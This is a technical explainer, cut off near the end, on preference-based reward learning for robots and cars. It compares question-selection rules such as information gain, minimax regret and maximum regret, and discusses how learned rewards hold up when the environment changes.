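# Preference questions that target only current decisions: query efficiency against robustness to changed environments

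## Learning a reward function from few preference questions

In preference-based reward learning, a machine learns what a person wants from it by showing them two behaviours at a time and asking which is better. It uses the answers to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores states or behaviours by how much the person values them, and then plans behaviour with a high score. For example, a self-driving car might show a new passenger two simulated lane changes, one quick and close to the vehicle behind, the other slower and with more room, and the passenger picks the second. After dozens of such choices, the car may have learned enough to drive that road the way the passenger likes.

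Skipping questions whose answers could not change how the car will drive saves the passenger time, but it can leave the car without information it needs later. On an empty road, the car would skip every question about how much speed the passenger would give up for more distance from other vehicles. That trade-off greatly affects how the car should drive once the road is busy, and by then the passenger may no longer be available to answer.

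A reward can also be learned from numerical ratings or demonstrations. People rate behaviours unreliably, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) point out in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. One demonstration carries more information than one comparison, but demonstrations are hard to give on a robot arm with many joints. They can also mislead. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

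### Environment, policy and reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) defines it with a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment; a set of actions; a probability distribution over starting states; and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These parts make up the environment. The reward function is separate because it belongs to the person.

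A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions up to the end of the task, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. (Some versions use a discount factor, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.)

Work that aims to get by on few questions mostly assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of a state. In the driving task of Bıyık and Sadigh there are four: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to other vehicles. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is a list of weights that say how much the person cares about each, then

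r(s) = w · φ(s)  and  R(A) = w · Φ(A),

where R(A) is the return of trajectory A and Φ(A) adds up the features along it. For a policy π, the expected return is w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's occupancy: the amount of each feature that it collects on average.

Because the learner is assumed to know the features, it only has to find four weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant does not change any preference, so Bıyık and Sadigh restrict w to vectors of length at most one. Under this assumption, however, if the passenger cares about something that is not on the list of features, the learner cannot recover it with any question.

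### What one answer reveals

People do not always pick the option they value more, least of all when the two are close. The standard model of a noisy answer is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))).

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the person's answers are. When β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either trajectory, and when β is large, they almost always pick the one with the higher return. The probability of each choice depends only on β times the difference in return. If this product is 1, the person picks the better trajectory about 73% of the time, and if it is 3, about 95%.

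With a linear reward, the difference in return between trajectories A and B is w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)). Any feature on which the two trajectories are equal drops out, so the answer gives no direct information about that feature's weight. For example, a passenger's choice between two lane changes at the same speed does not directly show how much the passenger values speed.

The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible weight vectors. When the person gives answer q to question Q, Bayes' rule turns the old distribution into a new one:

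P(w | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, w) · P(w).

Suppose only two weight vectors are possible, a cautious one and a hurried one, with equal probability. The passenger picks the roomier lane change, which a cautious passenger would do 90% of the time and a hurried one 20% of the time. Multiplying each of these by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.10, and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.82 for cautious and 0.18 for hurried. These become the starting probabilities for the next question. The procedure assumes that an answer depends only on the present question and on w, not on earlier questions. Real weight vectors form a continuum, so programs approximate the distribution with a sample of them. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000.

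### Choosing the next question

A choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information. Computers can generate hundreds of thousands of simulated trajectories, but each comparison takes a person's attention. Zhou and Biyik (2026) observe in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that asking for thousands of comparisons often does not scale. Because human answers are scarce, it matters which questions the learner asks.

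A query rule (also called an acquisition rule) is the criterion by which the learner picks its next question. The simplest rule picks at random. The two standard alternatives are parameter-targeted, meaning they score a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the weights, whether or not behaviour depends on those weights.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the first of these, volume removal, to comparisons of trajectories. Multiplying the current distribution by the probability of an answer shrinks it, most of all at weight vectors that made the answer improbable. The volume removed is the amount that disappears before rescaling. Since the learner cannot know the answer in advance, the rule scores a question by the smaller of the two possible removals,

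score(Q) = min { E[1 − P(A | Q, w)], E[1 − P(B | Q, w)] },

where E is the average over the current distribution of w, and picks the question with the highest score.

The rule can give a useless question the highest score. The two averages always add up to one, so no score can exceed one half, and Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two identical trajectories attains this maximum. A person shown identical options answers at random, and either answer halves the weight everywhere in the distribution, so rescaling leaves it unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice because the numerical search tends to settle on some other question before it finds this one. The questions it settles on can still be very hard to answer, as in their example of a household robot asking whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9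 or 5.1 metres per second.

Their replacement is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about w:

IG(Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, w)].

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weight vectors the person might have. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the person finds obvious.

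The table scores four questions by both rules, for a learner that has narrowed the reward down to two equally probable candidates.

| Question | P(A) under candidate 1 | P(A) under candidate 2 | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Candidates disagree, answers noisy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Candidates disagree, answers certain | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
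| Candidates agree | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Volume removal weeds out the last question but cannot tell the first three apart. Information gain ranks them as one would want.

Finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so both rules optimize only the next question. For information gain, with a finite set of possible questions and setting aside sampling error, this approach is guaranteed to obtain 95% of the information that the best sequence would give if it uses about three times as many questions. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule, which subtracts a penalty for each question from its information gain and ends the questioning when no remaining question has a positive result. Information gain is measured in bits about w, and a bit about a weight that never affects the drive counts as much as any other, so the learner may keep asking about that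 weight.

### What the standard rules save

*Asking Easy Questions* compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, using 100 random weight vectors in place of people. Learning was faster with information gain on all four. Human participants then answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. They found the information-gain questions easier. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour planned from the reward learned with information gain.

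The number of questions this saves depends heavily on the test. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random questioning needed about 958 questions to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10%. Information gain needed 563, about 40% fewer, and a third rule called boundary lookahead needed 413. On a test set without the closest pairs, boundary lookahead needed only about 50 to reach the same error, so most of its 413 questions had gone toward predicting near-ties correctly.

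Choosing questions more carefully can help further when the robot can ask only a few. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot identify which features the person's earlier input left unresolved and ask comparison questions about those. In simulation, this beat the standard active method by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions.

All of this work measures success by the learned reward or by the preferences it predicts. A common measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Better scores on such measures may not lead to better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained neural-network reward models on 12 tasks, using 60 simulated answers per task and five methods of tracking uncertainty. Information gain was the only one of three query rules that did at least as well as random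 questioning with all five methods. The methods differed in how well they predicted held-out preferences, yet the policies trained on their rewards performed about equally well. Perhaps some of what the better models learned made no difference to the tasks, but Zhou and Biyik trained the policies on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which could also hide differences.

In Bıyık and Sadigh's user study, ten people compared drives, and 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving. However, the scenario fixed the car's speed, so only the steering had to be planned. A badly wrong weight on speed, one of the four features, would therefore have gone unnoticed.

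### Regret and shift

Regret measures the error that the passenger actually experiences. It is the value lost, by the true reward, from following the chosen policy instead of the best one. Write V(π) for the expected return of policy π in a given environment under the person's true weights. If π* is the best policy by the true weights and π̂ the best by the estimated weights, then

regret = V(π*) − V(π̂).

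Regret is zero whenever the estimate leads to a policy as good as the best, however wrong the weights are.

Suppose the passenger's true weights are 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on clearance from other vehicles, but the car has learned weights of 1 and 0. On an empty road, both available drives have full clearance (1), and their speeds are 1 and 0.5. The true and learned weights both favour the faster drive, so regret is zero. In traffic, the faster drive has speed 1 and clearance 0.2, for a true return of 0.76, while the slower drive has speed 0.5 and clearance 0.9, for a true return of 1.02. The car still picks the faster drive, so regret is 0.26. Alignment is 0.6 on both roads because it doesn't depend on the environment.

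The software library *APReL* (2021) offers a rule for choosing questions based on a measure of regret, alongside rules based on volume removal and information gain. The regret-based rule is meant to find the best behaviour rather than the reward function. Such a rule is decision-targeted, meaning that a question's value depends only on what its answer reveals about the best policy in the current environment.

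A shift is a change between the environment in which a system learns and the one in which it acts, such as the move from the empty road to traffic. It may alter the dynamics, as ice does, the starting states, or how other drivers behave. The 2020 article by Bıyık and colleagues describes a car that learns to merge in front of a few ordinary vehicles, then meets an aggressive driver unlike any in its training and causes an accident by copying what it was shown.

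In a shift, the environment changes but the person's values stay fixed. The passenger would answer any given question the same way before and after, and 0.6 and 0.8 remain the right weights on both roads. Bıyık develops separate methods for a different problem, in which the person's values change, as when a passenger comes to care more about speed after a year of commuting.

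## Which differences in reward change behaviour

On the empty road, the car with learned weights of 1 and 0 drove just as it would have with the true weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The occupancies of the two available drives, in the order (speed, clearance), are (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), so they differ by (0.5, 0). Because the clearance difference is zero, no weight on clearance could have changed the choice. In traffic the difference is (0.5, −0.7), so the weight on clearance can change which drive is better.

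The same calculation works when each state has a reward of its own. Then r is a list with one reward per state, and μ(π) lists the expected number of visits that policy π makes to each state. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, and Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both write the return of a policy as a product of this kind, V(π) = r · μ(π). The gap between two policies is therefore

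V(π₁) − V(π₂) = r · (μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)).

Adding a change δ to the reward changes the gap between the returns of π₁ and π₂ by δ · (μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)). If δ is orthogonal to the difference in occupancy between every pair of candidate policies, it changes all their returns by the same amount, and the best candidate stays the best. A question that could only reveal δ can't improve the current decision, so a decision-targeted rule gives it no value.

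This argument covers only the candidate policies. A large enough δ could make some other policy optimal, but the candidates include every policy that is optimal under a reward consistent with the answers. The argument therefore holds as long as r + δ is also consistent with the answers.

A change that is not orthogonal moves the gaps, but it may still leave the winner in place. Policy π is optimal under exactly those rewards that satisfy

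r · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ 0 for every other policy π′.

These inequalities define a flat-sided region of possible rewards. Once every reward consistent with the answers lies inside one such region, further questions cannot improve the decision, however large the region is.

### Behavioural equivalence

Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent relative to a set of environments if, among the policies the system could follow in each environment, both make the same ones optimal. For example, two rewards can be equivalent relative to the empty road alone but not relative to a set that also includes the road with traffic.

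*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses the most demanding version, in which the set contains every environment with a given list of states, whatever its actions, dynamics and discount factor. It assumes that reward depends only on the state. Two rewards are then equivalent only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding the same constant in every state gives the other. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four states always lead to the same behaviour, because subtracting 1 from each of the first rewards and dividing by 3 gives the second.

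In the later paper by Amin and colleagues, only adding a constant to the person's reward leaves behaviour unchanged. The system maximizes the sum of the person's reward and a known reward for the task, such as points for parking the car. Doubling the person's reward for courtesy to other drivers therefore changes how many parking points the car should give up to be courteous.

### The food map

Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects food for a person on a small grid containing an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear. The robot has four moves and cannot pass through walls. It knows that more food is always better, but not which foods the person prefers, and it can ask for ratings. Only two routes could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot therefore needs ratings of only the apple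 and the corn to choose a route, whereas a learner that tries to know all rewards equally well asks about all four foods.

With rewards in the order (apple, corn, cherry, pear), the routes have occupancies (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The difference is (1, −1, 0, 0), so the choice depends only on whether the person values the apple more than the corn.

Suppose that someone later moves a wall, and the robot must now choose between a route to the cherry and a route to the pear. The difference in occupancy becomes (0, 0, 1, −1). No food has a nonzero entry in both differences, so the two choices depend on separate rewards. If the learner's initial beliefs treat the foods as independent, Bayes' rule gives

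P(r | answers) ∝ P(answers | apple, corn) · P(apple, corn) · P(cherry, pear).

The questions do not change the last factor. Even if the person rated the apple and the corn a hundred times, the robot would learn nothing about the cherry and the pear.

A learner could instead assume that people who like apples tend to like pears, so the apple rating would shift its estimate for the pear. The main reward model that Lindner and colleagues use allows for such links because it includes a measure of how similar two states are. The accuracy of the pear estimate depends on the assumed link, which the person never confirmed.

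### Three kinds of skipped distinction

The distinctions that the robot can skip on the first map differ in what happens to them later.

| Skipped distinction | On the food map | Why the current choice ignores it | When it starts to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant added to every state's reward | Every square is worth 1 more | Both routes have four moves, so both gain 4 | Never, if all policies last equally long |
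| The value of something every candidate collects | The cherry | Both routes collect it once | When the robot has to give it up to get something else |
| The value of something no candidate collects | The pear | Both routes miss it | When it comes within reach, or a route to it becomes worth taking |

The cherry and the pear both have a zero in the first difference, so a decision-targeted rule treats them exactly like the harmless constant. Clearance on the empty road is like the cherry, since both drives have the maximum clearance.

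The pear may be too far away to reach in four moves, or reachable only by dominated routes, meaning that some other route is at least as good under every reward still possible. As answers come in, more routes become dominated. Once the robot is sure that the person prefers the apple to the corn, it drops the corn route and has no reason to find out how strong that preference is. If a later map offers a choice between the apple alone and the corn with the pear, the strength of the preference matters again.

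Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if it applies to every state, including the empty squares, and the policies run for the same length of time. Adding 1 just to the value of each food leaves both choices above unchanged, because the competing routes collect the same number of foods, but it could change a choice between one favourite food and two lesser ones. If a drive ends on arrival, an extra reward for every second on the road favours slower drives. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by studying tasks that never end.

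### When potential shaping is harmless

Potential shaping is a larger family of changes that can leave behaviour alone. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The system gains a state's potential when it arrives there and gives it back when it leaves. Over an endless trajectory everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, and that is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, a result that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) build on in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

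The guarantee that shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged carries over to new dynamics only if the learned reward depends on the state that the system actually reaches, so a learner cannot always ignore shaping.

Suppose a car is at a junction where the left exit leads to a bridge and the right exit to a tunnel. Both roads lead to the destination, and the passenger doesn't care which one the car takes, so all true rewards are zero. The bridge has a potential of 10, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 9 for reaching the bridge and −10 for leaving it. The −10 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9 and the total is zero.

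Suppose the learner stores rewards by state and action, with 9 for taking the left exit and −10 for leaving the bridge. This causes no problem until roadworks swap where the exits lead. The left exit then leads to the tunnel and earns 9, while the right exit leads to the bridge and earns −9. The car now strongly prefers the left exit, although the passenger is still indifferent. If the learner had stored the 9 as a reward for moving from the junction to the bridge, it would have applied to the right exit after the roadworks, and both totals would still be zero.

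This can happen whenever each action has only one possible outcome. Skalse and colleagues note that every shaping change can then be written as a reward on states and actions, because the action determines the next state.

The shaping terms also no longer cancel if the new environment has a different γ from the one in the shaping formula. If the task ends after n moves, a remainder of γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left, which depends on where the system stops. On the food map, shaping would be harmless only if all the squares where a route can finish had the same potential. The usual convention for tasks that can end early is to set the potential of every final state to zero. This rules out a nonzero constant potential, which fits with the trouble that an added constant causes on a drive that ends on arrival.

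Rewards that depend only on the state allow much less shaping, since the shaping term usually depends on the move as well. This is why Amin and Singh, who consider all environments, find that only scaling the reward or adding a constant leaves behaviour unchanged. A reward built from four driving features probably allows little shaping too, because the shaping term would itself have to be a weighted sum of those features.

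### What one environment can reveal

A natural remedy is to ask more questions in the current environment. Skalse and colleagues work out the limits of this approach for a learner with unlimited data and a person whose noisy choices follow the exponential model with a known β.

If the person compares whole trajectories from the usual starting states, the answers determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at all starting states, and any change to the reward for moves the system can never reach. If the person compares pieces of trajectories that may begin in any state, the answers determine the reward of every move the dynamics allow.

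On the food map, comparing whole routes is therefore enough to learn about the cherry, as long as the questions include routes that the robot would never choose. For example, the person could compare a route that collects only the apple with one that collects only the cherry. But if the pear is out of reach, comparing routes cannot reveal its value. A parameter-targeted rule would also fail, because none of the routes it could ask about includes the pear. The robot would have to ask for a rating of the pear, or show a path that starts next to it.

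Knowing only the optimal policy leaves far more reward functions possible, since any reward that keeps the same actions optimal in every state would fit. A decision-targeted learner aims to learn only the optimal policy and may stop once it has.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure the gap for a richer kind of data. They assume that the learner knows exactly how often an agent takes each action in each state, and that the agent takes better actions more often. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, the reward

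f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

explains the observed policy π. Here λ sets how random the agent's choices are, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and the sum runs over all next states. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, that is 100 free numbers out of 400.

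Because T appears in this formula, two rewards that explain the same behaviour under one set of dynamics can lead to different behaviour under another. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. If an action's outcome probabilities change, rewards that were equivalent before the change can give that action any expected value after it. For example, suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so the optimal policies are the same under both. If the dynamics change so that the second outcome is certain, the action's expected reward is 1 under the first pair and 0 under the second.

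This result applies to learners that know only a policy or the expected value of each action, not to learning from a person who compares trajectories and sees which outcome occurred. In this respect, comparisons prepare a learner for a changed environment better than demonstrations do.

### Adding environments

If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment in a set, they also do so in every subset. Adding an environment can therefore separate rewards that were equivalent, but it cannot make distinguishable rewards equivalent. Ignoring ties, the first food map divides all possible rewards into two classes, according to whether the person prefers the apple or the corn. Adding the second map splits each class by whether the person prefers the cherry or the pear, giving four classes.

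The rule applies when an environment is added to the old one, not when it replaces it. If someone removed all the walls so that the robot could collect all four foods, it would collect them whatever the person's tastes, since more food is always better. That map alone has only one class, so the robot doesn't need to ask anything. A shift can therefore make the decision easier or harder, but a learner that must handle both the old and new maps needs every distinction that either map requires.

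Data from a second environment can also narrow the set of possible rewards. Amin and Singh treat each observed policy as a set of constraints on the reward, so only rewards that satisfy the constraints from both environments remain. Cao and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The two must differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors that one set of free values v cannot have the same effect as the other. If the environments are nearly alike, the reward may be determined in principle, but small errors in the observed policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

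### Three standards of success

A learned reward can be right in different senses. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that a designer may not need the exact parameters, only a reward that ranks trajectories correctly or leads to the best policy.

The table applies these standards to the food map. The person's true rewards are (3, 2, 4, 1), and the pear is out of reach on the first map. The ranking covers every route available on that map, including routes that collect a single food.

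| Learned reward | Alignment with true reward | Ranks all first-map routes correctly | Regret on first map | Regret after the wall moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 8, 2) | 1.00 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 4, 9) | 0.66 | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 2, 1, 4) | 0.70 | No | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 3, 4, 1) | 0.97 | No | 1 | 0 |

The first learned reward has the right parameters except for scale, so it gives the best route on both maps. The second ranks every route on the first map correctly but fails on the new map, because none of the first map's routes includes the pear. The third gives the best route on the first map, but would wrongly rank the apple alone above the cherry alone. The last has an alignment of 0.97, but is the only one that gives the wrong route on the first map. A decision-targeted rule would favour the third reward over the last, and that choice loses 3 in reward after the wall moves.

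A correct ranking of trajectories can also be insufficient to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and x, from worst to best. The ranking is the same whether x is 1.5 or 100. But if the system must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two, it should take the certain outcome when x is 1.5 and the gamble when x is 100. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons without noise can fail for this reason. Noisy comparisons can succeed because the frequency of each answer shows how large the difference in reward is. This estimate depends on the right model of the person's errors and on asking the same question many times, and a learner trying to ask few questions will rarely repeat one that often.

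## Rules that ask only about the current decision

Before a learner can safely skip a question, it has to judge whether any answer could change the best policy. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) bases that judgement on the worst case.

### Minimax regret and when to stop asking

The learner starts with an interval for the reward of each action in each state. Let F be the set of all reward functions that fit the intervals. The worst-case regret of a policy π is

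MR(π) = max r · (μ(π′) − μ(π)), over all r in F and all policies π′.

The worst-case regret of a policy π is the largest amount by which any rival policy π′ can beat it under any reward function in F. The learner follows the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and this value is the minimax regret. Whichever reward function in F is the true one, no other policy can beat the chosen policy by more than this amount.

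Suppose the car can reach its destination through a park or past a market. Both routes cross the same bridge, and neither passes a nearby viewpoint. From what the car knows so far, the park could be worth 2 to 8 to the passenger, the market 4 to 5, the bridge 0 to 10 and the viewpoint 0 to 20. The park route looks worst if the park is worth 2 and the market 5, for a loss of 3. The market route looks worst if the park is worth 8 and the market 4, for a loss of 4. The bridge adds the same amount to both routes and cancels. The car therefore takes the park route, and the minimax regret is 3. (Choosing between the routes at random could lower it further. The method allows this, but the example leaves it out.)

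Most earlier work on uncertain Markov decision processes used a more cautious criterion called maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. Maximin would send the car past the market, because the market is worth at least 4 and the park might be worth only 2. It ignores the chance that the park is worth 8.

To narrow the intervals, the learner asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval. Regan and Boutilier note that the learner can also pose the question as a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble over two others.

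They compare two query rules. "Halve largest gap" asks about the reward with the widest interval. "Current solution" multiplies the width of each interval by the number of visits that the chosen policy or the opponent's rival policy is expected to make, whichever is larger:

score(s, a) = width(s, a) · max{μ(s, a) under the chosen policy, μ(s, a) under the rival}.

| Place | Possible reward | Routes that pass it | Halve-largest-gap score | Current-solution score |
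|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 2 to 8 | Chosen route | 6 | 6 |
| Market | 4 to 5 | Rival route | 1 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 to 10 | Both | 10 | 10 |
| Viewpoint | 0 to 20 | Neither | 20 | 0 |

The current-solution rule never selects questions about the viewpoint, but it does select questions about the bridge, whose value cannot affect the choice. It does so because the score uses the number of visits under each policy, not the difference in visits between policies. The rule is a quick heuristic that excludes only one of the two kinds of irrelevant reward in the example.

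After one wasted question, the bridge's score falls to 5 and the park comes next, so the car asks whether the park is worth at least 5. If the answer is yes, the park is worth at least as much as the market under every remaining reward function, so the minimax regret is zero and the car can stop asking. If the answer is no, the car switches to the market route, which can now lose at most 1.

The learner recomputes the minimax regret as answers come in and stops once it is small enough to accept. If the regret reaches zero, the policy is provably optimal, however wide the other intervals are. This guarantee requires every answer to be correct, because a single wrong answer can remove the true reward function from F. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

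They tested the rules on 20 random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, the minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions proved it. By the end, the halve-largest-gap rule had shrunk the total length of the intervals to 15.6% of its starting value. The current-solution rule had shrunk it only to 67.8%, yet it reduced regret faster. It generated no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few.

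A second test, on dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changes, had 900 combinations of state and action. Minimax regret and true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations on average. When the learner chose questions the same way but used maximin policies, they covered 68%. Much of the saving therefore came from using regret to pick the policies that guide the questions.

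Computing the minimax regret exactly is practical only for small environments. An approximation took under three seconds per computation on the server task, and on random environments its average error was well under 10%.

### Maximum regret between two possible passengers

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, apply regret to comparisons of whole behaviours and allow for mistaken answers. Their learner samples a set of possible weight vectors and plans the best path for each. Take two of the vectors, w₁ and w₂, with best paths A₁ and A₂. If the person's true weights are w₂ but the robot follows A₁, it loses this fraction of the best return:

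loss(A₁ | w₂) = 1 − [w₂ · Φ(A₁)] / [w₂ · Φ(A₂)].

The opposite mistake is to follow A₂ when the true weights are w₁. The symmetric regret of the pair is the sum of the two losses, and the rule weights it by how probable both vectors are, given the answers so far:

score(w₁, w₂) = P(w₁) · P(w₂) · [loss(A₁ | w₂) + loss(A₂ | w₁)].

The learner finds the pair with the highest score, shows the person its two paths and uses the answer to update the probabilities. After the last question, it follows the path that is best for the average weight vector. (For tasks described by costs, Wilde and colleagues use a ratio of costs instead.)

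The two drives in traffic from the first section have speed and clearance of (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.9). A hurried passenger with weights (1, 0) would lose half of the best return on the slower drive. A cautious passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) would get 0.76 instead of 1.02 on the faster drive, a loss of about 0.25. These losses add up to a symmetric regret of about 0.75. A third passenger with weights (0.8, 0.6) would also prefer the slower drive, so the symmetric regret between this passenger and the cautious one is zero, and the rule assigns no value to distinguishing them. On the empty road all three prefer the faster drive, so the symmetric regret is zero for every pair.

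In practice, many weight vectors can also lead to nearly the same path. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the Driver task, in which an autonomous car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

They compared their rule with information gain, which they call the entropy rule, on three tasks. In each run, a simulated user answered ten questions according to the exponential model. They measured the weight error, which is alignment rescaled so that zero is best, and the path error, the relative loss from following the learned path.

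On Driver, which has four features, the entropy rule learned the weights more accurately. Maximum regret had the lower path error between the second and eighth questions, and the entropy rule had slightly lower error for the last two. Overall, the two rules produced equally good driving, so the more accurate weights did not improve driving on that road.

The differences were larger on the other two tasks. Extended Driver adds features such as acceleration and sideways movement. After ten questions, the entropy rule's median path error was still about 0.05, and a quarter of its runs had errors of about 0.2 or more. With maximum regret, the median was close to zero by the eighth question. In the Mobile task, a robot crosses a space with 18 areas that a user has marked as desirable or undesirable. These areas and travel time give 19 weights. The two rules learned the weights equally badly, but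 maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while the entropy rule still had a mean path error of about 0.15 after eight.

The Mobile result is less surprising given that the sampled set contained only 5 to 32 paths, depending on the start and goal. Five reliable yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 32 alternatives, but they provide little information about 19 weights. The task therefore suits a rule for finding the best path without learning all the weights.

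Maximum regret also tended to produce easier questions, because it shows paths that differ greatly in value for at least one of the two possible users. On Driver, the simulated user picked the better path with a mean probability of 0.94, against 0.84 for the entropy rule. The gap was smaller on Extended Driver (0.96 against 0.92), and on Mobile both rules reached 0.99. The study used only simulated users, so it does not show whether real people would find the questions easier.

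Lindner and colleagues later tried maximum regret on their own version of Driver and got worse results than Wilde and colleagues had reported. They could not find out why because no public code was available. Their version also used a different reward model and measured regret as a difference in returns rather than a ratio, since some returns were negative and would have made a ratio meaningless. Wilde and colleagues had suggested using the difference. It is unclear how much the rule's advantage depends on such details.

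### Information about the difference in return

The maximum regret rule can use only comparisons between complete paths that might be optimal. Lindner and colleagues' rule, Information Directed Reward Learning, works with any type of question. It first identifies which difference in return must be learned, then selects the question that reveals the most about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against asking which policy is optimal. The learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy, which is usually infeasible. It would also use questions to distinguish policies with almost the same return, even though choosing the wrong one would reduce the return very little.

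Their rule starts with a method called Thompson sampling. The learner draws a few reward functions at random from its current beliefs and plans the best policy for each. These become the candidate policies. From them, the learner selects the pair whose difference in return is most uncertain:

(π₁, π₂) = the pair that maximizes H(V(π) − V(π′)).

It then picks the question whose answer is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about V(π₁) − V(π₂). After the answer, it updates its beliefs and, if there is enough computing time, draws new candidates.

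If the beliefs about rewards follow a normal distribution, both steps reduce to calculating a variance. Write d for the difference in occupancy, μ(π₁) − μ(π₂), and Σ for the matrix that holds the variance of each reward and the covariance of each pair of rewards. Then

Var[V(π₁) − V(π₂)] = dᵀ Σ d.

The first step picks the pair with the largest variance, and the second picks the question whose answer leaves the smallest variance. If beliefs about the rewards are independent, a question about a reward whose entry in d is zero cannot reduce the variance.

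The table applies this to the park and market routes. In this example, the car's beliefs about the three places are independent, with standard deviations of 2 for the park, 0.5 for the market and 4 for the bridge. The passenger gives numerical ratings with a random error of standard deviation 1. Before the passenger answers any questions, the variance of the difference between the routes is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25.

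| Place to ask about | Information about all rewards (bits) | Variance of the difference after the answer | Information about the difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Market | 0.16 | 4.20 | 0.01 |
| Bridge | 2.04 | 4.25 | 0 |

Ordinary information gain and the current-solution rule with the earlier intervals would both select a question about the bridge, while Information Directed Reward Learning selects one about the park.

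The rule can still learn more than the decision requires, because its first step measures how uncertain the difference is even when the learner already knows which policy is better. For example, the car may be almost certain that the park route is better, but by anything from 5 to 15, so the difference is still very uncertain although the choice is settled. Thompson sampling limits this waste, because the market route would rarely be best under a sampled reward function and so would usually not be a candidate.

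### Results from small grids to simulated robots

Lindner and colleagues used simulated answers throughout. They first tested their rule on small grids with randomly placed walls and objects, where it found better policies than the alternatives from a limited number of questions. It also did best on Driver, but only slightly better than information gain.

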